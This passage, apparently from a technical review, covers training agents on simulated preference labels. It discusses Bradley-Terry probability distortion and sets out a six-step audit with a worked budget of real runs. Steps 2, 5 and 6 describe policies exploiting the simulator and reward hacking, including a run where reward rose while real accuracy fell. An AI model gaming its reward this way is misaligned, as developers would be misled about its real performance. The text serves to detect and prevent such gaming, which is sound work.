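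After Bradley–Terry training on truthful comparisons, the model assigned 33% to 43% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 runs for that push. The share was already 33% with 16 comparisons per situation and stayed between 38% and 43% with 64 or more. Before training, Shi and colleagues had calculated the distribution that best fits the Bradley–Terry objective, and the trained models ended up close to it. In one situation, the model predicted a 36.7% probability of danger when the true value was 20.0%.

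An accuracy check could miss this. At 64 comparisons per situation, the model still identified the most likely outcome about 94% of the time. But when a robot used the original danger threshold, it wrongly rejected 13% of pushes, up from 1.7% before the training. Choosing a new threshold removed the resulting loss but required the true probabilities. When Shi and colleagues excluded four physically impossible outcomes, the model still misplaced about 29 points of probability, but the average loss was much smaller, at less than one point of utility per decision.

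The comparisons contained enough information to avoid the distortion. Shi and colleagues trained another model with a formula that accounts for how the judge chooses. In the cube example, a win for "middle" over "left" counts as evidence under this formula that the cube went right, and the formula recovers the correct probabilities. The model left at most 1.4 points on outcomes that never occurred, but the formula requires knowing the judge's rule exactly. Training directly on observed outcomes also avoided the distortion.

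For comparisons of single steps, RENEW uses the same Bradley–Terry loss. This is safe in its mazes because each move has only one correct result, which wins every comparison. It is riskier when an action can have several real outcomes, such as a user accepting or refusing an offer, because the loss can distort their predicted frequencies. After repairing a simulator this way, a developer should compare the predicted frequencies with real ones before using them to calculate action values. The distortion matters less when preferences train a policy, because the probability of a reply doesn't need to match how often an event occurs.

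### An audit in six steps

1. **Replay a random sample.** Draw stored labels at random, restore each decision point in the real environment, carry out both actions and let the current policy finish. If the labels compare whole attempts, replay the recorded actions instead. Groups selected by advantage-change querying can't replace this sample, because the selection makes their error rate unrepresentative. Judge outcomes and not how closely the simulated text matches. In one check by Mao and colleagues, 456 of 512 attempts reached a page whose clickable options differed from the simulated ones, but only 11 labels were wrong.

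2. **Plot agreement with real outcomes by margin.** Among pairs with different real outcomes, count how often the preferred action succeeded, separately for small, medium and large margins. Agreement should rise with the margin, which is the pattern that WM-PPO uses to weight its labels. If agreement falls at the largest margins, the policy may be exploiting the simulator. With one real run per action and true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, even a perfect label matches only 60% of these pairs.

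3. **Count each type of error.** Record false successes and false failures separately for each kind of action. Over-cooperative simulated users, for instance, may hide the failures of one kind of reply and not another.

4. **Compare with shuffled and majority-vote labels.** Swap the simulated outcomes between candidates, as suggested earlier for WM-PPO, and check the new labels against the same real outcomes. Then use the policy's most common action as the label. If that does as well as the original labels, the simulator may only be confirming what the policy already prefers. Neither comparison needs new real runs.

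5. **Repeat the audit as the policy changes.** A low error rate at the start is not enough. *SimHack (2026)* found that a policy's initial rate of reward hacking didn't determine when the problem would become common in training. Changing the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of runs could also change how it developed. The developer should therefore audit again after changing any of these.

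6. **Set a rule for stopping before training starts.** Base it on real results, since the training reward can keep rising as performance gets worse. In a run described in *What Broke & Why (2026)*, the reward rose while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer plans 120 training updates, each with 16 groups of eight simulated attempts, for a total of 15,360 attempts. The following audit would use about 24% as many real runs.

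| Check | When | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay 300 random attempts | At the start and every 30 updates | 1,500 |
| Try both actions for 300 labelled pairs | At the start and after 60 updates | 1,200 |
| Test the policy on 200 held-out tasks | At the start and every 30 updates | 1,000 |
| **Total** | | **3,700** |

Three hundred replays are enough to notice a large change in the error rate. At the rates Mao and colleagues found, the developer would expect about 11 false successes early in training and 38 later. A sample with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%.

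The labelled pairs should include 100 from each of three margin ranges. Suppose the real outcomes differ in 40 of the 100 pairs in one range. If the label is right in 28 of those 40, random guessing would get 28 or more right less than 1% of the time. If the label is right in only 23, random guessing would get 23 or more right about one time in five, and the developer has no good reason to train on labels in that range. These figures assume that the two actions in each pair are already known. If the developer has to sample an alternative from the policy, many attempts will repeat the first action. Gao and colleagues found a different action within eight tries in 62% to 67% of cases in ScienceWorld and 40% to 61% in ALFWorld.

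Some of these runs can also serve as training data. If the developer already executes four groups per update, choosing one at random provides 240 random replays every 30 updates. These replays give less information than 240 attempts at different tasks, because each group contains eight attempts at the same task, which often share an error. The simulator saves real runs only if the whole audit takes fewer of them than training in the real environment would.

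The developer could end a run when simulated success is rising but real success is at least six points below its best level in two consecutive tests. A rule based on one test would have ended the best schedule that Mao and colleagues tried too early, because its success fell from 59.5% to 52.5% before rising to 68.5%. The developer should also stop using labels from any range of margins where the labels no longer do better than chance.

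After stopping, the developer can return to the checkpoint with the best real results, add the replayed runs to the world model's training data, and audit a new set of labels before continuing. The developer should test the final policy on different tasks, because choosing the best of five checkpoints on the same 200 tasks makes its score on them look too high.
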